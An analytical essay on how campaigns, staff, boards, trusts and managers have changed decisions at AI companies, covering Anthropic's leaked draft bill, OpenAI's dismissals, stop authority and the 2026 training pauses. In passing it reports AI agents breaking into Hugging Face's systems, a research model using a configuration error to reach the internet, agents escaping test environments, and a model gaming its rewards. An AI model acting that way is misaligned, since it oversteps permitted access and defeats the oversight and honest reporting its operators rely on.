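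A campaign can also end one city's use of an algorithm but barely affect the company that sells it. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the crime prediction software PredPol, its maker changed its name to Geolitica and kept selling to other cities. Another police technology company bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and still maintained versions of its software.

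### Why 24 out of 40 is not a success rate

Johnson and colleagues did not mean their 40 cases to represent all campaigns, so the 60% success rate among them is not an estimate of how often campaigns succeed. They started with cases they knew and added others from incident databases, web searches and conversations with experts, including members of an advocacy group. From these they chose cases that covered different fields and had enough public documents for an accurate timeline. They stopped when they found no new themes in new cases. This is a sensible way to study how campaigns unfold.

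Case reports can overstate how often campaigns succeed, because successful campaigns attract more press coverage than those that fail early. Suppose that 40 of 360 campaigns succeeded. If 60% of the successes but only 5% of the failures were documented well enough to be included in the collection, it would contain 24 successes and 16 failures. The apparent success rate would be 60%, while the true rate would be 11%.

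The correction is simple if one knows how unequal the selection was:

true odds = odds in the collection ÷ k

Here k is how many times more likely a success is to enter the collection than a failure. The collection has 24 successes to 16 failures, so its odds are 1.5. In the example k is 12, so the true odds are 1.5/12 = 0.125, or one success for every eight failures. If successes and failures were equally likely to be collected, k would be 1 and the 60% would be correct. Nobody knows the real k, and it could even be below 1, because a company that quietly drops a plan after a private complaint leaves no public record, while an algorithm that stays in use keeps producing incidents for the databases.

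The researchers counted a system as abandoned if at least one user had dropped it, which raises the figure further. PredPol, for example, had contracts with dozens of police departments. If 30 departments each had a 5% chance of dropping a product, there would be a 79% chance that at least one would drop it and the product would count as abandoned, even though a typical campaign against it had only a 5% chance of success.

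The reasons in the public record may also be wrong. Few owners explained why they had stopped, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that some responded to shareholders or to financial projections that never became public. They report that many organisations cited the *Gender Shades* audit when they suspended the sale or use of facial recognition. These citations suggest that the audit contributed, but a company that had already decided to stop for other reasons would also have reason to cite a respected study.

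A better count would start before anyone knows the outcomes. Researchers could list every open letter that staff at frontier AI companies publish from January 2027, record what the signers request, and check what the company has done after one year and after three. There might be only a dozen letters, but researchers would not have picked them for their success.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The 2026 pressure campaigns are too recent for us to judge their lasting effects, but their dates are unusually clear. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed overriding state AI laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework Anthropic proposed. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

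*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft bill would have let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could have suspended a model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

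Many safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft AI bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July, and might make stopping a dangerous model even harder. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes one critic who called the bill "astonishingly bad" and another, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in key ways. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026), a Russian news report, noted that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objected instead that the bill could harm start-ups.

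Two days after the leak, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the wording on state laws. He also agreed to reconsider the damage thresholds and to look for ways to stop companies from shopping around for lenient evaluators. He defended the court-order requirement as a guard against abuse and pointed out that the thresholds came from California law. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) reprints much of his reply.

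The leak and the criticism very probably caused this promise. It came within days and answered the critics point by point, and Anthropic had no other obvious reason to make it that weekend. But the company promised only to revise a draft, and it seemed to concede little on the question that Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, considers most important. States would still have been unable to halt the training or use of a dangerous model themselves.

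Anthropic made a larger change on 30 November, when Amodei promised to make strong AI legislation one of his top priorities, with states "largely free to adopt stronger protections" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). This change is harder to credit to October's critics, because the politics had shifted in the meantime. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 19 November, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act released an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). By then a bill overriding state laws was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic gave up little by no longer asking for one.

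Bullock proposed a good test, which is to write the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. He predicted the company would not.

Most of the public criticism came from outside the company. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to speak up, and Mowshowitz hurried to publish so that employees could ask questions. If employees complained to managers in private, their complaints may have had more influence than all the public posts about the bill, and a case report based on public documents would credit the wrong people.

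### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the same month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave was his communication with METR, and that it provided no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said he was told that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

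According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Wiblin found the reasons suspicious because they differed from person to person, although all three meetings took place at the same time. He also mentions later Wall Street Journal reporting that traced the dismissals to a leak investigation.

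Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right, but either way the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking up. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that they feared this was already happening, and asked the company to keep its promise to let in outside monitors. An engineer who thinks colleagues lost their jobs for talking to an evaluator will probably say less to the next one. That weakens several kinds of outside pressure, because reporters, evaluators and regulators all depend on people inside the company to tell them where to look.

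The case also complicates the idea that scarce staff are powerful, because scarcity seems to protect a large group much better than it protects the few people who first notice a problem. Experienced AI safety researchers are hard to replace, but OpenAI could manage without three of them more easily than a company could manage without thousands of engineers. A large group also spreads the risk. If Google had dismissed 30 people over the Maven letter, each signatory would have faced about a 1% risk of dismissal. OpenAI's staff had shown how much power a large group can have in 2023, when most of them threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman.

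### Customers and shareholders

Customers sometimes push a company to take more risk. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI quickly made its own agreement with the Pentagon, and some users responded by campaigning for people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Within days, OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance to the agreement.

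The boycott was easier to join than many consumer campaigns because users could switch to a rival chatbot in minutes, without having to persuade their friends to switch too. But employees and legal experts were criticising the agreement at the same time, so the new wording can't be credited to the boycott alone. It is also hard for outsiders to check how much the wording restricts what the military does.

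The dispute may also have affected Anthropic's draft bill. Wiblin could understand why a company that had fought with the administration all year did not want to give it wide powers over AI models, and Bullock made a similar point. If they are right, pressure from a government customer to loosen one set of safeguards led the company to lobby for weaker government oversight in general.

Shareholder votes have the weakest record. Resolutions on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta failed in 2025, as earlier resolutions on Rekognition had. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold most of the votes, so a resolution they oppose cannot pass. Founder control doesn't explain the failures at Amazon, where Jeff Bezos held far less than half of the votes. Google's staff won on Maven and Dragonfly even though its two founders could have outvoted all other shareholders. Investors considering a resolution therefore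 have more reason than workers to check who holds the votes.

### Wiblin's case for outside pressure

Wiblin argues that pressure on AI companies from staff, journalists, experts and advocates has a "pretty remarkable" record for the modest effort people have put into it. He says this is because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear their staff will come to see them as the villains, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. The second reason is supported by Amodei's claim that other companies take an interest in a practice once recruits cite it as a reason for choosing Anthropic. Wiblin adds that AI now moves so fast that there often won't be time to wait for legislation.

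The failures show where this argument needs limits.

| Case | Cost of giving way | Publicity | Result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, Google | One contract, with hopes of more | Leak, wide coverage | Google left | Pledge against weapons work dropped in 2025 |
| Dragonfly, Google | A possible return to search in China | Leak, wide coverage | Google ended the project | No launch since |
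| JEDI, Microsoft | Up to $10 billion in revenue | Open letter | Microsoft bid and won | No change |
| Oil customers, Amazon | Large cloud customers | Open letter | Amazon kept them | No change |
| Rekognition before June 2020 | Small | Audits, staff letter, shareholder votes | Sales to police continued | No change |
| Rekognition from June 2020 | Small | Nationwide protests | Amazon paused police use | Planned for a year, then extended indefinitely |
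| Pentagon agreement, OpenAI | Some contract terms | Boycott, wide coverage | OpenAI added wording | Too early to tell |
| Draft bill, Anthropic | Possibly stricter rules | Leak, expert criticism | Anthropic promised a rewrite | Too early to tell |
| Dismissals, OpenAI | Taking back staff it says it cannot trust | Wide coverage | OpenAI defended them | No change |

Companies mostly refused demands that threatened a lot of revenue and gave way on the others, which explains much of the difference in outcomes. Dragonfly is a partial exception, though Google could not be sure that China would ever have let it launch. Publicity alone did not change OpenAI's decision about the three researchers. Staff scarcity explains little of the difference, because every company in the table relied on engineers who were hard to replace. It may still be necessary for pressure to work, but testing that would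 require cases from companies that can easily replace their staff.

Three of the successes began with a leak, whereas Microsoft and Amazon had openly sought business from the Pentagon and the oil companies. A leak lets critics accuse a company of hiding a project as well as pursuing it, which may be harder to defend. This is only a guess, because there are so few cases, and companies may also be more likely to hide projects they already suspect they couldn't justify.

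In the successful cases, companies ended a contract or a side project, suspended service to one group of customers, or changed the wording of a document. None had to stop developing its main product, which is the main reason to doubt that the same methods could make a frontier AI company halt the training of its next model. Wiblin's first reason might still apply, since some managers share the critics' fears, but his second is weaker if researchers who want to build would leave a company that stopped.

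But his claim is about results per unit of effort, so it can hold even if many campaigns fail. The Idaho settlement took 2,000 hours of lawyers' time. If a public campaign takes 100 hours, campaigners could run 20 for the same effort and do as well if just one succeeded. The break-even success rate would be 5%, well below the 11% in the invented example.

The 100 hours in this calculation would leave out the years of research behind an audit like *Gender Shades* and the careers of people who lose their jobs. The calculation also assumes that the successes are worth about the same. The Idaho settlement guaranteed that people whose care the algorithm had cut would keep their original budgets, while Anthropic promised to reword a bill that had not been introduced in Congress.

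## Case reports of boards, owners and chief executives

An AI company's directors and chief executive can order it to stop something, while campaigners and most employees can only ask. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used a board's strongest power when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but the decision was reversed after four days.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business at the time, and its board could dismiss the chief executive without anyone's permission. On 17 November it removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts how staff revolted, investors put heavy pressure on the board, and Altman came back. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. The board's formal power to dismiss a chief executive was not enough to make the dismissal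 last.

Altman held no office at OpenAI during the four days before his return. He got his job back because the company could not do without the people who supported him. A less popular chief executive would probably have stayed dismissed, so the case is weak evidence that chief executives prevail over boards.

The case is better evidence that staff and investors prevail, though it is hard to separate their influence. The order of events gives some evidence that the staff mattered more. When investors pressed for Altman's return over the first weekend, the directors appointed a different interim chief executive. They gave way only after nearly all the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave. But the threat was easy to make because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire them. The staff were also defending their chief executive, so their success does not show that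 staff could overrule one.

Or perhaps this board handled its decision badly. It gave the staff one vague sentence of explanation, and directors with a documented case and a successor whom the staff respected might have held out. If so, boards are still a promising intervention and mainly need to prepare better. This explanation is hard to refute, because almost any decision that fails looks badly handled afterwards.

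A later independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. The episode therefore did not test whether the board could stop the release of a dangerous model. Boards may be better at this than the events of 2023 suggest, because staff would have less reason to revolt over one delayed release than over the loss of a popular leader. They may also be worse at it, because directors depend on managers to tell them what a model can do, whereas they could decide for themselves whether they trusted Altman.

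### Who can stop a model now

Stop authority is the power to halt the training, release or use of a model. The table shows who has it, or can appoint the people who do, at three companies.

| Company | Who | Formal power | Known use since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Final decision on every release | Postponed a model in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit | Halt a release, even of a model that meets the company's safety thresholds | No halt made public |
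| OpenAI | The nonprofit's board | Appoint and remove every director of the business | Dismissed Altman, under an earlier structure |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Appoint and remove four of seven directors | Appointed directors, no halt made public |
| Anthropic | The founders | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the other three directors | Too new to judge |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's executives and board | Ordinary authority over a division | No halt made public |

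OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities, gives the chief executive a great deal of control. A Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, decides whether to release the model, and may accept any remaining risk. The group cannot "filibuster", so the leadership can decide without it. The board can reverse the decision afterwards.

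The Safety and Security Committee is the main check on the chief executive. OpenAI had already made it an independent board committee with the power to delay releases, as Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported. In October 2025, California's attorney general secured that power in a signed agreement. The committee can now require changes to safety procedures, including a halt. Its powers over the company's rules are less clear. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, managers present important changes to the committee "for oversight", but the text does not require its approval.

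State attorneys general had this influence because they supervise charities, and a charity controlled OpenAI. The company wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. California's attorney general set conditions for not objecting, and Delaware's completed a separate review that month. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns only 26% of the business but kept the right to appoint and remove all of the business's directors. Stokel-Walker quotes Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, who considers these terms stronger than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mostly have made charitable grants.

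This is one of the clearer successes among interventions in AI companies, because the officials could withhold something the company needed and the final terms improved on the earlier ones. Former employees and charities that had campaigned against the original plan share the credit. The intervention also has limited use, since neither Anthropic nor Alphabet had a charity's assets to convert, and officials have most influence before they approve a deal.

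The right to appoint directors does not guarantee their independence. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the business's board, where, Aprill says, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has made two partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the business's board as a non-voting observer.

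### Four seats out of seven

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and the trust has four board seats to the founders' three. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, so outside investors cannot outvote them on those matters.

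A majority of one is fragile, however. Suppose the three directors whom the founders elect always side with management, and each of the trust's four directors has an 80% chance of voting to stop a dangerous release. If they decide independently, the chance that all four vote to stop it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the trust had five of the seven seats, only four of its directors would need to vote to stop the release, and the chance would rise to about 74%. The 80% figure is invented, and real directors influence one another. The trust can replace a director who sides with management, but perhaps not before the release.

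Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the trust arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped select the first trustees, which could preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. Frazier also could not recall any explicit requirement that managers let the board make decisions such as whether to release a dangerous model. So even if the trust controls most of the board, the board may not get to vote on such a release.

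Google DeepMind has no trust or foundation above it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) describes its parent, Alphabet, as a traditional for-profit corporation. Google DeepMind is therefore a useful contrast to OpenAI and Anthropic, but differences in funding complicate the comparison. Alphabet can pay for AI research out of its other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have needed outside investors.

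### Powers that nobody has used

The known halts have come from management. In the summer of 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight model in years, a week before its planned release, to allow more safety tests. Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch* quotes his reason, that a model's weights can't be recalled once they are out. The model came out in August. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company cut off internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw kinds of failure that its tests had missed.

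The committee and the trust may still have power, because managers who expect a veto may never propose what the committee would reject. Suppose managers want to release 20 models that the committee considers too dangerous, and they drop more of these plans the likelier a veto is. If v is the chance of a veto, they attempt 20 × (1 − v) releases, and the committee blocks 20 × v × (1 − v).

| Chance of a veto | Dangerous releases attempted | Blocked | Released |
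|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A count of vetoes can't distinguish a powerless committee from an all-powerful one. Neither blocks anything, but the company releases all 20 models under the first and none under the second, because managers hold back models they expect that committee to reject. Evidence that managers had delayed or changed a model because they expected an objection would help, but companies seldom disclose it.

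### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, news organisations reported that OpenAI had paused a large training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) partly confirms this but describes two separate decisions. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, apparently before the run had begun, while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

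OpenAI gave two reasons. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. The company also said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release for models at the Critical level. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports that much of the work on Astra stopped for this reason. The hold is evidence that managers will sometimes follow their own rule even when doing so is burdensome. The new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

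But managers had to work out most of what the rule required. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical models. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and in August it was still promising a revision.

Outside pressure could also explain the pause. By the time OpenAI announced it, staff at several AI companies had petitioned the US government for help with pacing. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, notes that lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had to get through a voluntary federal review. Most managers whose product had just attacked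 another company would stop to fix the fault, so the two-week pause shows little about Altman himself. The hold on the largest run is better evidence about him, because OpenAI also wanted more proof that its models would behave as intended, which goes beyond fixing a security flaw.

Anthropic announced its own pause two weeks later. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes it as a several-week pause in training unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause, of the higher-risk environments used for reinforcement learning, and reports that some were still waiting for review at the end of August.

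Some of Anthropic's earlier decisions are stronger evidence of self-restraint, because they came before the summer's incidents and were not responses to a public scandal. In February it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. However, a model that games its rewards is also a worse product, so a manager who cared only about sales might have made some of the same decisions.

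Neither company's August account names the person who ordered the pause or credits a board committee or trust. OpenAI did give people well below the chief executive some authority to stop activity. Its safety, security and research teams are expected to pause an activity if monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Nolan calls this pause automatic, but OpenAI's wording leaves the decision to people, who can hesitate. At Anthropic, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and training on those environments continued.

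The effect of the pauses is uncertain. In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. This second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI's teams of AI agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their test environments, which the company fixed before training resumed on 1 October. The hardening in August had clearly not been enough, though the September incident might have been worse without it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators, found further weaknesses in a pilot review and had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

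The two-week and 11-day pauses add up to 25 days. Gizmodo accused the laboratories of paying lip service to a slowdown while continuing to train and release models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

### Rules that managers can rewrite

Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was more predictable. It tied safeguards to what a model could do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

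Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, the same month it discarded three days of training. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, quoting *TIME*, reports that Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously. A later revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), confirms the main change. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

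Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the results were a weak basis for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards that the old policy would have required for later models might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited a RAND report that found that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

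The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, submit some reports to outside reviewers, and set public safety goals and grade itself on them. These measures increase disclosure, but none obliges the company to stop. The policy has also begun to change often, with five of its eight revisions coming between February and July 2026.

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. The company admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it loosened the rule in anticipation of a conflict, before the rule had forced it to give up its competitive position.

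The earlier race game gives this defence some support, because it shows that Anthropic can restrain a rival with a conditional promise when the rival would race under an unconditional one. If Anthropic promises to pace whatever happens, its rival gets 3 by pacing and 4 − c by racing, where c is the loss each company expects from a catastrophe. The rival therefore paces only if c is greater than 1. If Anthropic instead promises to do whatever the rival does, the rival gets 3 by pacing and 1 − c by racing, so it paces even if c is zero.

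Anthropic has adopted conditional commitments of roughly this kind, which apply when it "can be confident" that the other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. But the argument works only if the companies can check on one another and believe the promise. Until they can, such a commitment requires very little of Anthropic, whereas the old one applied immediately. The revision also makes any new promise less believable, because rivals have seen the company withdraw one.

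OpenAI loosened its rules earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had once ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but that under its April 2025 framework it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework is more restrictive than Fortune's summary suggests. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it does so publicly, judges that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and stays more protective than the rival.

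Under that framework, the chief executive or a designee also decides on changes to it, after a recommendation from advisers whom the leadership appoints. Managers can also reorganise the staff who supply the evidence. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each type of risk now report to its head of safety.

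Voluntary rules can still be useful. Anthropic says its original policy led it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. If they copied Anthropic, its managers influenced other leading companies as well as their own. But the British government was also asking the leading companies for safety policies in the autumn of 2023, so some of them might have written one anyway.

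### Whether any structure can resist the market

In a study published by the AI Now Institute in November 2026, Lévesque asks whether the different structures of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic affect what the companies do. She concludes that they all "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. She argues that AI is so expensive to develop that companies set aside a public mission when it threatens fundraising. Anthropic, for instance, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026 despite revenue of $33.2 billion.

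Comparing the three structures is sensible, and OpenAI's successive changes of structure also allow a comparison over time. But OpenAI made those changes partly because it needed more capital, so it is hard to separate the effect of the structure from the effect of that need. The conclusion is also too sweeping, because Anthropic lost federal customers when it refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, and both companies accepted delays to their research that summer.

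Carter (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, also argues from law that benefit corporations and trusts are too weak against the commercial pressures of AI development. Carter proposes a new kind of Delaware company, the "Artificial Intelligence Corporation", with one board for management and another for technical oversight, much as German companies have a separate supervisory board. Its models would have to pass checks during development. Carter treats OpenAI's 2023 crisis as proof that existing structures fail. But the review traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, so the crisis is stronger evidence that a board can be weak than that profit defeated safety.

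Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, also doubts that companies can restrain themselves. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* argues that large investors push managers to deliver returns immediately or face replacement, and compares an unregulated industry to a badly refereed football match in which even clean players begin to foul. Strine wants companies to be strictly liable initially for harm their AI causes, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

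Strine still thinks boards can do some good if they understand the business. At Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, most directors were respectable people who apparently did not know that the company was using its own shares to insure itself against a fall in its share price. Anyone who had asked managers to explain the scheme would have seen the problem. Strine therefore recommends a board committee for the company's central risks, directors who have seen the AI at work, and a way for employees to raise concerns. Anthropic's trust could face the same problem, because having no financial stake in the company does not help its trustees understand the models.

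Defenders of the special structures can answer that investors have less power over founders who control the vote. An investor who dislikes a six-week delay at Anthropic can sell shares but cannot outvote the founders to replace Amodei. Public benefit status also gives directors a legal reason to put safety ahead of profit in a particular case. But both protections depend on who holds power. Founder control would protect a reckless founder just as well, and under Delaware's benefit corporation law, shareholders, but not the public, can sue to enforce the public purpose.

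Defenders might reasonably add that these structures exist for rare decisions with very high stakes, which may not have come yet. If they haven't, nobody has evidence that the structures work.

### How much one reversal can show

These cases support the broad claim that management matters, because the companies themselves decided on every known halt in 2026, without a regulator's order. They are weaker evidence that different managers would have acted differently. OpenAI and Anthropic have different leaders and structures, yet both paused some training soon after similar incidents, as one would expect if a shared pressure caused both pauses. Anthropic's changes before the summer and its decision to drop the pause pledge, which no outsider had demanded, are better evidence of its managers' own influence. A dated record of who proposed, opposed and approved each decision would help distinguish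 the managers' influence from shared pressure.

The small number of cases is a more basic problem. Suppose one observer thinks boards are inherently weak, and expects staff and investors to reverse 90% of dismissals like Altman's. Another thinks boards mostly fail through poor preparation, and expects 40% to be reversed. Someone who considered both views equally likely before November 2023 should then give the first a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%. There has been only one such reversal, whereas four independent ones would raise the probability to about 96%.

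More cases from the same few companies would not be fully independent. Altman and Amodei co-founded the companies they run, and many of their employees joined partly because of them. A hired successor might have less power over the board and less freedom to delay a model.

The most informative event would be an open dispute in which OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's board blocked a release that the chief executive wanted. If the model stayed unreleased for months while a rival sold an equivalent, the formal powers would appear to work in practice. If the directors lost their seats within a week, it would be much harder to blame the 2023 outcome at OpenAI on one board's mistakes.

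## Evidence from inside companies

Public evidence seldom shows which pressure changed an AI company's decision. The company chooses which reason to announce, several pressures often build within the same few weeks, and outsiders don't hear about objections that managers quietly accept. Internal messages, drafts and minutes could fill these gaps, because people write many of them before they know what the company will decide.

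In process tracing, a form of theory-based evaluation, researchers use such material to test what caused a single decision. They work out what evidence each possible cause should have left, then look for it. In what social scientists call a "hoop test", they look for evidence that is close to essential to an explanation. If a staff letter caused a delay, for example, managers must have known about the letter before they ordered the delay. Showing that they didn't would rule the letter out, but showing that they did would prove little. In a "smoking gun" test, researchers look for evidence that is hard to explain in any other way, such as a private memo in which managers agree to delay because of the letter. Finding the memo would nearly settle the question, but not finding it would mean little, because managers rarely write so plainly.

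### One delay, four explanations

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June. On 20 May it announces a delay until 15 July "for further testing". An outside assessor had told managers on 8 May that the model sometimes hides its mistakes. On 12 May, staff objected to the release. A new law requires a risk report with every model released on or after 1 June, and the company had not finished its report. On 18 May a rival postponed its own model, so releasing first became less urgent.

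| Possible cause | Dated documents to expect | A find that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor's finding | The finding (8 May), an order to repeat the test, the new results | The new date depends on passing the assessor's test |
| Staff objection | The objection (12 May), managers' replies, notes of a meeting | Managers offer the delay after engineers refuse to work on the launch |
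| Legal duty | Legal advice, a schedule for finishing the report | The release date moves whenever the report's date moves |
| Rival's move | Messages about the rival (18 May), a new sales forecast | Managers confirm the June date on 17 May and drop it the next day |

Dates can rule out an explanation. If a memo dated 16 May shows that the company had already postponed the release, the rival's announcement two days later can't be the cause, unless managers knew about it in advance. If nobody ran new tests during the six weeks, the assessor's finding is a much less likely cause.

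A researcher can put rough numbers on this. Suppose the four explanations seem equally likely at first, and the 16 May memo also orders a test for hidden mistakes. The researcher thinks that such a memo would exist with probability 0.6 if the assessor or the staff caused the delay, 0.1 if the law did, and zero if the rival did. A second document shows that the new test copies the assessor's tasks, which the staff had never seen. That has a probability of 0.5 if the assessor was the cause, and 0.05 if the staff or the law was. Multiplying each starting probability by these figures, and rescaling so that the results add up to 100%, gives:

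| | Assessor | Staff | Law | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After the memo | 46% | 46% | 8% | 0% |
| After the test tasks | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0% |

These probabilities are invented, and people could dispute real ones. But two people who disagree about the cause can at least see which document they interpret differently.

A failure to find documents is evidence only if the researcher has looked where they would be. Suppose that when staff objections change a decision, they appear in internal messages 90% of the time but in the press only 5% of the time. A researcher who searches all the internal messages and finds no objection can cut the odds that staff changed the decision to about a tenth of what they were, whereas finding nothing in the press would barely lower them.

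The calculation treats the causes as mutually exclusive, but they may have worked together. The staff may have objected because they had read the assessor's finding. Even if the assessor caused the delay, the company might still have missed the release date without the assessor, because the legal report was also late. If the schedule shows that the report would have been ready on 10 June, the law alone would have delayed the release by nine days, and the assessor added the other 35 of the 44 days.

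### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders have begun to gain access to some of this material. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may otherwise talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

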